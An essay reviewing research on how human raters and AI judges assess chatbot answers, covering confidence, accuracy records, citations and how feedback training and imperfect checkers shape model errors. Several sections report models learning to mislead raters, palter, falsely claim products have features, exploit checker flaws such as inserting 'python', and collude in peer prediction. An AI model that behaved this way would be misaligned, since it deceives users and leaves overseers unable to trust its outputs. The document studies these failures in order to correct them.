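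### Confident people who turn out to be wrong

When people want the same outcome, confidence is often a useful guide to who is right. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, put 56 students into pairs and paid them to pick a suspect from nine photographs. On most trials, one partner had a good computer-made likeness of the suspect and the other had a poor one. They could talk but not show each other the likenesses. The partner with the better likeness tended to be more confident and to win the other over. In a later experiment, the effect was similar when pairs used instant messaging, so confidence can persuade through text alone.

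This works because neither partner gains by bluffing. Pulford and colleagues contrast it with buying a used car, where the buyer has good reason to doubt a dealer who confidently promises that the car will last five more years. Feedback training rewards a model for winning the rater's approval, so its confidence is more like the dealer's than the partner's.

Vullioud and colleagues gave participants the same advice from a confident adviser and an unconfident one. Participants were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but trusted the unconfident one more once they learned that the advice was bad. Other participants chose between advisers who differed in competence. A competent adviser whose advice failed lost less trust than a confident one, so people seem to penalise misplaced confidence as well as the mistake.

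Pozzi and Mazzarella also considered the evidence behind a speaker's claim. In two experiments, with 108 and 109 participants, people read statements from two witnesses to a car accident. Both witnesses identified the same passenger, but only one was confident. In the first experiment, both were wrong, and participants later learned that the passenger had an identical twin. In the second, both were right, but camera footage later showed that neither could have seen the passenger's face.

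In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), 444 people chose a partner for a task with a cash prize. Some read a candidate's claim to have done better than the vast majority in a practice round. Others watched a video in which he didn't mention the practice round but sat expansively and spoke with assurance. Participants then learned that both he and a cautious rival had scored below average.

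The table gives the share of participants who chose the confident speaker over the cautious one.

| Experiment | At first | After learning who was right or how they scored | After learning how good the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses, both wrong but with a good excuse | 63% | 22% | 63% |
| Witnesses, both right by luck | 65% | 74% | 49% |
| Partners, confidence in words | 68% | 40% | Not tested |
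| Partners, confidence in posture and voice | 69% | 67% | Not tested |

In all four cases, about two-thirds of participants chose the confident speaker before they knew anything else. Confidence reduced trust only after participants learned of an error or weak evidence, and confidence shown through posture reduced it very little even then. On a six-point scale, the candidate who expressed confidence in words led his rival by 1.2 points at first and trailed by 0.4 afterwards, while the one who showed it through posture still led by 0.4. Tenney and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the study with 201 people and a harder task. When 311 people judged female candidates, confidence expressed in words again lost more of its advantage than confidence shown through posture.

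They attribute the difference to plausible deniability. Nobody can prove that a relaxed posture was a claim to have done well, and nonverbal confidence did backfire when it was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false. A chatbot's polished prose may work like the posture, because it makes every sentence sound authoritative without stating how confident the model is in any of them. "1819, 90% confident" is more like the boast, because anyone who learns that the date is wrong can fault the model for its stated confidence. But a rater in feedback training usually has only the information in the table's first column, because nobody tells them which answers were false.

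### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much that missing information matters when the adviser is a language model. Students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions by text with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

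In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students did not. Both experiments ended with a question the student had been unsure about. In a third experiment, 420 students were randomly assigned to learn the answers or not, and the last question was one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The table shows how often the model changed the student's mind in the last conversation.

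| Last question | Did students learn the answers? | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student right and confident | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student right and confident | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who never learned the answers were about as likely to follow a model that had been wrong four times in a row as one that had been right four times in a row. The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, students reported that the always-right model made fewer mistakes than the always-wrong one, but this did not affect which model they followed.

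Knowing the subject gave students some protection against false claims. In the first conversation, before the model had any record, it persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Those conversations were about questions students felt sure about. On questions they were unsure about, where raters most need help, true claims were no more persuasive than false ones.

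Seeing the model's earlier answers helped students resist a bad adviser but made them easier for a good one to mislead. In the third experiment, 67% of students who had seen the model get four answers right then gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38% of those who had the same adviser but never saw those answers. A good accuracy record could similarly make raters less likely to catch a good model's occasional errors. Following the record would still be sensible on average, but a rater who always sides with the model that has the better record gives the developer no information beyond the record itself.

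A bad record does not fully protect raters either. Some students in the third experiment received only a one-line hint that named an answer without arguing for it. Among those who learned the answers, an always-wrong source persuaded 6% with a hint and 21% with a conversation, so fluent argument partly overcame the evidence of four straight mistakes. In a fourth experiment, a good record helped AI advisers more than human ones.

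These students built up their own record one answer at a time, whereas a public record would give raters a summary. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that, in earlier research on AI-assisted decisions, information about a system's accuracy could increase people's reliance on it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people watched an AI system make errors on 10%, 30% or 50% of tasks. The more errors they saw, the less they would pay to use it, but whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made no consistent difference. People may notice how often a system fails but not where, which is a reason to give raters separate figures for each subject.

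A record is most useful when the two answers come from different models. Suppose two models give different dates for the Menai bridge and exactly one is right. If one model gets 90% of such dates right and the other gets 60%, and their errors are independent, the chance that the first is right is

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 86%.

If both answers come from the same model, as they may in feedback training, they share one record, so a rater who chooses by record alone has a 50% chance of picking the better answer. The rater can still use the record to decide how carefully to check, but not which answer to prefer. Stated confidence and sources, however, can differ between the two answers.

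### When doubt is informative

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* also reports that people rely less on a model that conveys uncertainty, though this may not mean they judge better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that only some ways of communicating uncertainty have helped people rely on models appropriately.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 70 correctly and 30 incorrectly. It expresses doubt about 30 of its answers, and a rater rejects those 30. If 20 of the doubtful answers are wrong, the rater rejects 67% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones. If the model expresses doubt at random, about 9 of the doubtful answers are wrong, and the rater rejects about 30% of each. Reliance falls by the same amount in both cases, so a researcher who measured only reliance could not distinguish them.

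A rater who sees "80% confident" also has to know whether to believe the number. Pozzi and Mazzarella describe a "presumption of calibration", in which listeners assume that confidence matches accuracy until they have reason not to. Raters who never learn the right answers would have no reason to drop that assumption. Yet the models that Damani and colleagues trained were much less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question, so raters also need a record of how closely a model's stated confidence has matched its accuracy.

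In ordinary use, a chatbot's expressions of doubt have at most a small effect on whether people check its answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify the user's next message after each of 489,283 chatbot answers. When the user was replying to a checkable claim, 28.7% of messages questioned it. Some asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?"), and others disputed the answer. Most of the answer features studied were associated with more of both. Only uncertain wording was associated with a statistically clear shift towards asking rather than disputing, and the shift was small. The transcripts do not show whether the questioned answers were wrong, and a user who asks the chatbot for confirmation is consulting the same source again.

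*Fostering Appropriate Reliance* found that contradictions within a model's explanations affect how much people rely on it, and *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* describes people as more sensitive to a model's consistency than to its correctness. In feedback training, raters already see two answers side by side. If one dates a bridge to 1819 and the other to the mid-1820s, at least one must be wrong, and an interface that highlighted the conflict would show the rater what to check.

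### Citations that nobody opens

Chatbots mention sources far more often than they provide them. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of answers that received a relevant user reply mentioned research, reports, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The saved transcripts may lack some links that users saw on screen, but probably not enough to explain so large a gap.

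*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with links, even irrelevant ones. The 303 participants each asked ten questions and rated their trust in the answers. The study randomly showed them no links, one link or five. Some of those who saw links got relevant search results, while others got links chosen at random from earlier participants' questions. Relevant links raised trust more than random ones, but five links raised it no more than one.

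Participants could see a link's address by resting the mouse on its number, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with links (just under 10%). They trusted those answers less than the ones they didn't check, but the study cannot show whether checking lowered their trust or distrust made them check. Clicking through to the page takes more effort, and few people in the survey reported by The Decoder said they did it often.

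*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a setting closer to feedback training. Visitors asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models that could search the web, and voted for the better one. The team analysed more than 12,000 votes with the formula that turns the difference between two reward scores into a probability, adding terms for features of the answers. For a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it.

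Voters favoured answers with more citations almost equally whether the citations supported the answer's claims (coefficient 0.285) or were irrelevant (0.273). If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit advantage on the study's scale gives an answer a 57.1% chance of winning when the extra citations support its claims and 56.8% when they are irrelevant. A reward model trained on such votes would learn to reward citations almost regardless of what the cited pages contain. These are correlations, and voters also favoured longer answers, so citations may not explain all of the preference.

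The voters had one advantage over contractors because they had written the questions and knew what they wanted. But a developer pays contractors for their time and could require them to open links. It could also show them the relevant passage, as WebGPT did, or have a program test each citation first and mark those that pass. Automatic checkers miss some unsupported claims, though, so a mark could mislead. People who trust a random link would probably trust one with a tick even more.

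### Giving the record to an AI judge

An AI judge can receive an accuracy record in its prompt and, unlike a busy contractor, will at least process it every time. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested how six models use such a record. Each model saw a log of two villagers' forecasts of a river's level over twenty weeks. One villager had been right 18 times and the other 10. All six gave a new river forecast more credence when it came from the better forecaster, with increases of 16 to 41 points out of 100.

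The models were less predictable on other subjects. Five of them also gave the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more credence on the natural causes of village events, such as whether conditions in the goat pens had caused a fever, but almost no extra credence when the same villager blamed spirits. Llama-3.3-70B barely applied the record outside river forecasts. That seems more reasonable, because success at predicting a river is weak evidence about the cause of a fever. An AI judge that sees a model's record on historical dates might likewise give that record too much weight when judging medical claims, unless the prompt includes a separate record for medicine.

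Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, tested whether AI judges do better when someone scores them. A reporter announced the colour of a chip drawn from one of two urns, and a model gave a number for how far it trusted the report, with 0.5 meaning that the report carried no information. The reporter told the truth 80% of the time, but the model was not given this figure. In some sessions, the program scored the model's number over several rounds with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better.

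OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at a low reasoning setting, gave the reporter an average trust of 0.81 when it was not scored. When it was told that it would be scored but was never shown whether the reports were true, its trust stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds in almost every session. When it was scored and also shown the truth after each round, its trust rose from 0.51 to 0.76.

Scoring alone also made Claude Sonnet 5 and a larger OpenAI model discard most reports in the first round. But Claude Haiku 4.5 improved, discarding 10% to 27% of reports instead of 50% to 90%, and Claude Opus 5 did not change. One possible reason models chose a trust of 0.5 is that it guarantees a score of 0.75, while a trust of 0.8 earns 0.96 if the report is true but only 0.36 if it is false.

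Two details complicate the lesson that AI judges need to be both scored and shown the truth. First, no group saw the truth without being scored, so the experiment cannot show that scoring helped. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues used feedback well without being scored, which suggests that feedback matters more. Second, Luna averaged 0.808 points per round when it was scored and saw the truth, but a fixed trust of 0.81 would have earned about 0.84. The unscored model's assumption of honesty happened to suit a reporter who told the truth 80% of the time. It would have done badly with a reporter who usually lied, and only a model that saw the results could have learned that the reporter was lying.

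### Should raters know whose answer it is?

A record usually comes with a name, and names can distort judgement. Guan draws on an earlier study in which people read obscure, meaningless statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. In a sample of 301 participants, average credibility on a seven-point scale was 4.34 for the scientist and 3.69 for the guru. The six language models tested mostly favoured the guru until Guan rewrote the statements in physics vocabulary.

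*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports a similar problem when AI judges rate political arguments. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument a strength of 0.36 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when the prompt attributed it to College Republicans. A civil-rights argument scored 0.74 with CODEPINK as the source and 0.72 with College Republicans. The effect therefore depended on how the source fitted the argument, so subtracting a fixed bonus for a favoured source would not remove it. Two of the six systems tested showed little of this effect.

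None of these experiments used the names of AI companies, but a rater who admires one developer could easily judge its answers too leniently. Training on those ratings would then reward that developer's typical style and mistakes. This is a good reason for the usual practice of hiding developers' names from raters.

The case against hiding the source is that a name can be evidence. Loi argues that ignoring the source makes sense when a judge can inspect the claim directly, but that most of what AI systems assess is testimony, where the source's identity and motives are relevant. The same applies to human raters. A rater comparing a summary with the text beside it doesn't need to know which model wrote it, but one who can't check a bridge's opening date may have little else to go on.

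An interface could show the rater the record without the name, for example "right on 92% of historical dates". The study by Arnold and colleagues offers some support for this. In single-round sessions without scoring, Luna at a high reasoning setting discarded 46% of reports when the prompt described the reporter as Black and 9% when it described the reporter as white, though the reports were equally reliable. After several rounds of scoring with the truth revealed, trust depended largely on the reporter's record instead of race, and the racial gap in trust fell below 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested.

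The rater could also judge twice, first without the record and then with it. Loi wants AI judges to keep their view of a source separate from their view of its argument, and recording both judgements would do this for human raters. The developer could see which verdicts changed and send those answers to someone with time to check them. The first judgement would also preserve what the rater noticed in the answer itself, which would be lost if they just followed the record.

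### An experiment with paid raters

A developer could settle much of this by randomly assigning its own contractors to different versions of the rating interface. The answer pairs should contain real mistakes by current models on questions whose answers the researchers know but most raters do not. Raters would have the same time and web access as in their normal work.

| Group | What appears beside each answer |
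|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing |
| Name | The model and its developer |
| Record | Past accuracy on the subject, without a name |
| Name and record | Both |
| Confidence | The model's stated probability of being right |
| Shuffled confidence | A probability taken from a different answer |
| Sources | Links |
| Tested sources | Links, with a note on whether each supports the claim |

Half of each group would learn the correct answer after every pair, and the other half never would. Comparing results for real and shuffled confidence scores would show whether raters benefit from the information or just react to seeing a number. Comparing the two groups that see a record would show whether adding the brand name makes raters' judgments worse. Some pairs should include a false answer from the model with the better record, because raters who trust the record might miss those errors.

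The main result would be how often raters chose the more accurate answer, along with the detection rate and the share of true answers they wrongly rejected. Distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 65% takes about 1,470 independent judgements per group, by the formula used earlier for accuracy records. If each rater judges 50 pairs and the correlation between one rater's judgements is 0.05, each group needs about 5,100 judgements, or roughly 100 raters. Sixteen groups would need about 81,000 judgements, costing about £60,000 at three minutes each and £15 an hour, which a large developer could afford.

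The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that learning the answers may matter more to raters than any label. If so, a developer could routinely include questions with known answers in each rater's work and tell the rater the results straight away. But if seeing a model's accuracy record without its name helped even raters who never learned any answers, the developer could add the record to every comparison between different models with almost no extra work.

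## Does the cost of an error reach the model?

Training a model for raters' approval makes it give fewer false answers of the kinds raters catch and more of the kinds they miss. The result can be a more accurate model or one whose errors are harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) investigated which of these happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

### Raters who missed more errors after training

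The team compared 7-billion-parameter models before and after feedback training, on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote Python programs. For each task, raters judged the outputs for 250 questions without knowing which version had produced them. The 35 people who judged answers about passages had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. The 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes for each and could run the code. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

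| Task and source of the training reward | Raters' error rate, before and after | False outputs that raters caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 70.4%, 52.1% |
| Passages, votes from Chatbot Arena | 40.8%, 48.2% | 53.3%, 29.8% |
| Passages, earlier ratings of the same task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 59.0%, 34.9% |

Training raised the raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely increased how often the outputs were correct. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so carelessness does not explain the result. The trained model's programs had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so raters had to rely on a few simple tests, which wrong programs often passed.

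A later ICLR Blogposts article by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, disputes the results for passages. They report that the training code had cut each passage to its first few hundred words. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage. A model trained this way can learn to sound convincing but has little chance to learn to be right.

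The critics repeated the training for the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, gave both models the full passage and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They did not repeat the study with human raters.

In a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team replies that popular training software often shortens texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to read it. The second point fairly describes hurried raters, but few developers would knowingly train a model on questions about text missing from its input.

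The results for programs hold up better. The experiment's code had shortened about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. However, a program earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests, not by being judged by people. Wen and colleagues chose those tests because raters in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple ones. The result therefore shows what happens when training rewards a shallow check like the ones raters make.

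The critics accept that training on human approval can encourage a model to mislead people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds evidence from a shopping benchmark. After feedback training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, up 48% from the baseline. The responses also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

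### Reward models that mark down doubt

A reward model might fail to reward honest doubt even if every rater did. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of answers from a standard test of reward models and added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each. When the same answer appeared with a high score and with a low score, the reward models consistently preferred the high-score version, even if the answer was the worse of its original pair. When the better answer had the low score and the worse answer had the high score, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than before.

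The bias has persisted through several generations of reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one then at the top of a public ranking, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. A reward model like this would give a lower score to an honest "mid-1820s, but I'm unsure of the year" for the Menai bridge before any rater saw it.

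Developers can reduce the bias without knowing which answers are right. Fein and colleagues found the pattern of activity inside each reward model that distinguishes hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. This reduced the bias in all five models. The corrected models also tended to score plain answers above hedged ones on questions where they had picked the right answer, and below them where they had not.

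Leng and colleagues tried two other remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers that they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score r during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − average recent score)(stated confidence − 0.5).

High stated confidence raises the reward for an answer that scores above the recent average and lowers it for one that scores below. On a test of common sense, ordinary feedback training left Llama-3-8B with a calibration error of 0.17. Retraining the reward model reduced this to 0.12 and adjusting the score to 0.05, with accuracy at about 77% in both cases.

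Both remedies use raters' preferences as the standard. If raters like "1819", the model gets a higher reward for stating that date more confidently. The adjustment formula is also linear in stated confidence, so it pushes confidence towards 0% or 100%, whereas a proper scoring rule would reward the model most for stating the true probability.

### What a missed error does to a penalty

The error penalties and stakes described earlier depend on somebody being able to tell which answers are false. The detection rate d shows how much of a penalty remains when the checker misses some errors.

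Suppose a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A false answer loses L if the checker detects it and earns 1, like a right answer, if not. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then has an expected score for answering of

p + (1 − p)[(1 − d) × 1 − d × L] = p + (1 − p)(1 − d − dL).

This is above zero when

p > 1 − 1/(d(1 + L)).

If the checker catches everything, d is 1 and the threshold is L/(1 + L), as before. To keep a threshold of t when some errors go undetected, the trainer needs a larger penalty:

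L = 1/(d(1 − t)) − 1.

| Detection rate | Confidence above which answering pays, if L = 3 | Penalty needed for a threshold of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 3 |
| 75% | 67% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 7 |
| 25% | 0% | 15 |
| 10% | Answering always pays | 39 |

At a detection rate of 25%, a 3-point penalty no longer discourages any guess that has some chance of being right. A false answer gains 1 point three times out of four and loses 3 points the fourth time, so it averages zero points.

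Missed errors also distort the confidence a model states. The Brier-based reward trains the model to state the probability that its answer will be accepted, which is 1 − (1 − p)d, where p is the probability that the answer is right and d is the share of errors the checker catches. If the answer "1819" has a 40% chance of being right and the checker catches half of all errors, training favours a stated confidence of 70%. A reader who knew the detection rate could calculate the original 40%, but the developer would first have to measure and publish that rate.

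These results assume that the model can estimate p, that the checker never rejects a right answer, and that it is equally likely to catch any false one. A trainer cannot make up for a poor checker just by raising the penalty, because larger penalties are risky if the checker sometimes rejects right answers. With L = 7 and d = 50%, a checker that wrongly rejects 10% of right answers raises the threshold from 75% to about 94%. If it wrongly rejects 12.5%, even a model certain to be right gains nothing by answering.

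Real errors also differ in how easy they are to catch. Suppose half of a model's false answers are obvious and the checker catches 90% of those, while the other half are subtle and it catches 10%, for an average detection rate of 50%. With a penalty of L = 3, an obvious error loses 2.6 points on average, but a subtle one gains 0.6. Training then removes the obvious errors and reinforces the subtle ones, which lowers the detection rate towards 10%. Subtle errors would lose points on average only if the penalty exceeded 9.

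### Random mistakes and mistakes a model can exploit

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers and concluded that the kind of mistake a checker makes matters more than how often it makes it. In one study, the trainers reversed the reward on a random 40% of maths questions, and the model still reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% when the rewards were right. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained "python". The model learned to include it, and by the end only 0.6% of its answers were correct, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker.

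The first result is consistent with the calculation above, in which random misses were enough to undo a penalty, because the two involve different choices. When the choice is between a true answer and a false one, the true answer still earns more on average as long as the checker rejects false answers more often than true ones. In the calculation, the alternative to a doubtful answer is "I don't know", which has a fixed score of zero, so every missed error raises the average score for answering. A mediocre checker may therefore be good enough to teach a model mathematics but not to teach it when to abstain.

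Checkers also tend to catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a checker without an answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. With L = 3, answering would be worthwhile above 63% confidence at the first rate and at any confidence at the second. That study compared different models, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how much more often a model in training produces errors that it can exploit. The closest equivalent for human checkers is the fall from 70.4% to 52.1% for programs, which would lower the threshold from about 64% to 52% at L = 3.

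### Why the developer has to look for missed errors

A developer cannot calculate the detection rate from its own training records. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by comparing a case where every answer the checker accepted is right with one where some are wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in both cases, so even detailed training records would look the same, and the developer would see the reward rising in both.

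The remedy is an audit, in which someone who can establish the truth rechecks some of the answers. Suppose raters approve 800 of 1,000 answers and reject 200. Historians then check a random sample of each group and find that 10% of the approved answers and 60% of the rejected ones are false. That implies the raters missed 80 errors and caught 120, or 60% of all the errors. Auditing only the rejected answers would reveal none of the missed errors.

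Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct training, adding a term to each update that makes errors the checker accepts less likely and right answers more likely. When they trained a language model without this term, reward rose while correctness fell. Adding it reversed the trend. The term works only if it is strong enough to outweigh the original reward's tendency to reinforce errors. Their analysis covers a checker that never rejects right answers.

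*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) deals with wrongly rejected answers. A simple rule checks each answer, and a small language model rechecks answers that the rule rejected. The trainer uses these second checks to estimate how often the rule is wrong and corrects the training updates to account for it. This does not help with the date 1819 if the rule accepted it, because only rejected answers are rechecked.

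### How each cost reaches the model

A penalty changes a model only if it affects the numbers that training adjusts. The table applies the earlier four-part test to each proposal.

| Proposal | Who finds the error? | Who pays first? | How soon? | Does the model change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback training | A rater | The model, through lost reward | Within weeks, through the reward model | Yes, but missed errors are reinforced |
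| Error penalty or stake in training | An answer key or checker | The model | At the next update | Yes |
| Error penalty on a public test | The evaluator | The developer, through a lower rank | Days or weeks after release | Only if the developer trains for the test or chooses versions by it |
| Public accuracy record | Evaluators | The developer, through lost customers | Months | Only in a later version |
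| Citation check in the reward | A program or rater | The model | At the next update | Yes |
| Citation shown to a reader | A reader who opens it | The reader, through time spent checking | Whenever someone checks | Only if the reader's complaint enters training |
| Lawsuit | The person harmed | The developer | Often years | Only if the developer retrains it |

A public test can influence a model even if the developer never trains on it. A developer that makes ten candidate versions and releases the one with the best score has used the test's penalty to choose which parameters customers get. The effect is weaker than that of training, because the developer can only choose among versions it has already made.

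The slower routes also carry less information. A penalty in training applies to one answer. A fall in sales shows the developer that customers are unhappy, perhaps with accuracy and perhaps with the price. A court ruling identifies a specific false sentence, but the model that wrote it may be off the market by then.

For the financial loss to affect the model, someone at the company must change its training, for example by collecting questions about lawsuits and penalising false accusations. That person needs a checker, which will miss some errors. Liability and public records can give the company a reason to fund better detection, but they cannot replace it. The company might also just add a filter that blocks one complainant's name, without changing the model.

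### Waiting for the consequences

Raters normally judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses hindsight simulation, which shows the rater a likely outcome of acting on the answer before asking for a rating. The rater no longer has to predict whether the advice will turn out well, so a model gains less by making a bad choice sound good.

They tested it with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see a table of three products with their prices and features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy, learned whether the product met the customer's needs and then rated the chatbot. The team trained another chatbot on ratings given before the outcome was known. When a simulated customer wanted a television with 8K resolution and none of the three had it, the chatbot trained on immediate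 ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said none did.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. Utility in the table is −1 for a purchase that does not meet the customer's requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
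|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers were about equally happy with both chatbots before they learned the outcome, so a developer that collected only immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one. Training on the shopping task with hindsight ratings also raised the model's average score on a separate set of hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50, while training with immediate ratings resulted in a score of 0.43.

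The method suits shopping because the product table contains the correct answers and the customer soon discovers a mistake. In the museum label example, a simulated visitor would complain about "1819" only if the model playing the visitor had the right year. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation need not be perfect, because the chatbot cannot influence it and so gains nothing by distorting it. That removes a reason to deceive customers, but a chatbot could still get the top score for a mistake that the simulator shares. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that advice with complicated, long-term effects would need more elaborate simulations.

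Waiting for real outcomes would avoid the simulator's mistakes, but a developer would need to know what each user did with an answer and how it turned out, and many users would never report back. The wait ends on a known date for a forecast but may never end for a claim about history.

### Claims without an answer key

Peer prediction tries to reward truthful answers when nobody knows the truth. Economists developed it for surveys and crowdsourcing. The idea is that an honest, informative answer should help an observer predict what other informed people will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after seeing another's. The second model scores

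ln(probability after seeing its answer) − ln(probability before).

Suppose the expert gives a 20% chance that model B will answer "1826". If reading model A's answer raises that to 60%, A scores ln 3, or 1.10. If it lowers the chance to 10%, A scores −0.69.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what the models expect of one another, no model can raise its expected score by lying while the others are honest. If the models' expectations differ, the result holds approximately with enough models and experts.

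To test the method, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Training on direct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter judge model worked less well.

Training that restores a model's honesty does not necessarily teach it anything new. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that had not been trained to deceive. Peer prediction may therefore help with a model that has learned the correct date, 1826, but outputs 1819. There is less reason to expect it to help with a model that has learned the wrong date. If several models learned 1819 from the same web pages, that answer would probably predict the others' answers best and earn the highest score.

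The method also works worst on general knowledge, where the correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. Another weakness is that deceptive answers earned more than honest ones when at least two of four models had instructions to deceive and a 7-billion-parameter expert did the scoring. Results were better with a smaller expert, but Qiu and colleagues regard collusion between models as an unsolved problem.

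*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) describes a method in which several models judge another model's answers and earn rewards that make truthful reporting their best strategy. The method improved factual accuracy on several tests. But it involves no training, so the model that produced the error doesn't change, and so far it covers only factual questions.

### Experiments that would settle it

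A developer could test whether a model learns to exploit its raters by training three copies with a penalty of L = 3 on questions whose answers the developer already knows. The first copy would lose points for every false answer. For the second, a program would mark a random half of the false answers as right. By the calculation above, the second copy should answer once its confidence reaches 50%, instead of 75%. Human raters who initially catch about half of the errors would judge the third copy's answers. If the raters caught a smaller share of the errors as training went on, the third copy would have learned to make errors that people miss.

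This would not need a large sample. Detecting a fall from 70% to 52%, like the one in the study of programs, takes about 110 false answers from before training and 110 from after, if the judgements are independent. The developer should also ask all three copies questions on subjects that the training did not cover, to see whether any new habit of saying "I don't know" carries over to them.

Outsiders could run a similar test of public accuracy records. Suppose an evaluator finds 1,000 errors in a model, publishes a random 500 and keeps the rest secret. When the next version comes out, the evaluator asks all 1,000 questions again. If the new version corrects 70% of the published errors and 50% of the secret ones, publication probably explains the difference of 20 percentage points. But the developer may only have patched the published questions. To check for this, the evaluator could choose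 subjects at random, publish some of the errors in each and see whether the unpublished errors in those subjects also became rarer.

The effect of a lawsuit is harder to test because nobody can assign lawsuits at random. But a court or regulator could ask the company to switch off any filter and put the original question to its current model. It could then ask the model the same kind of question about a hundred other people. The answers would show whether the company had corrected one accusation or made false accusations rarer in general.
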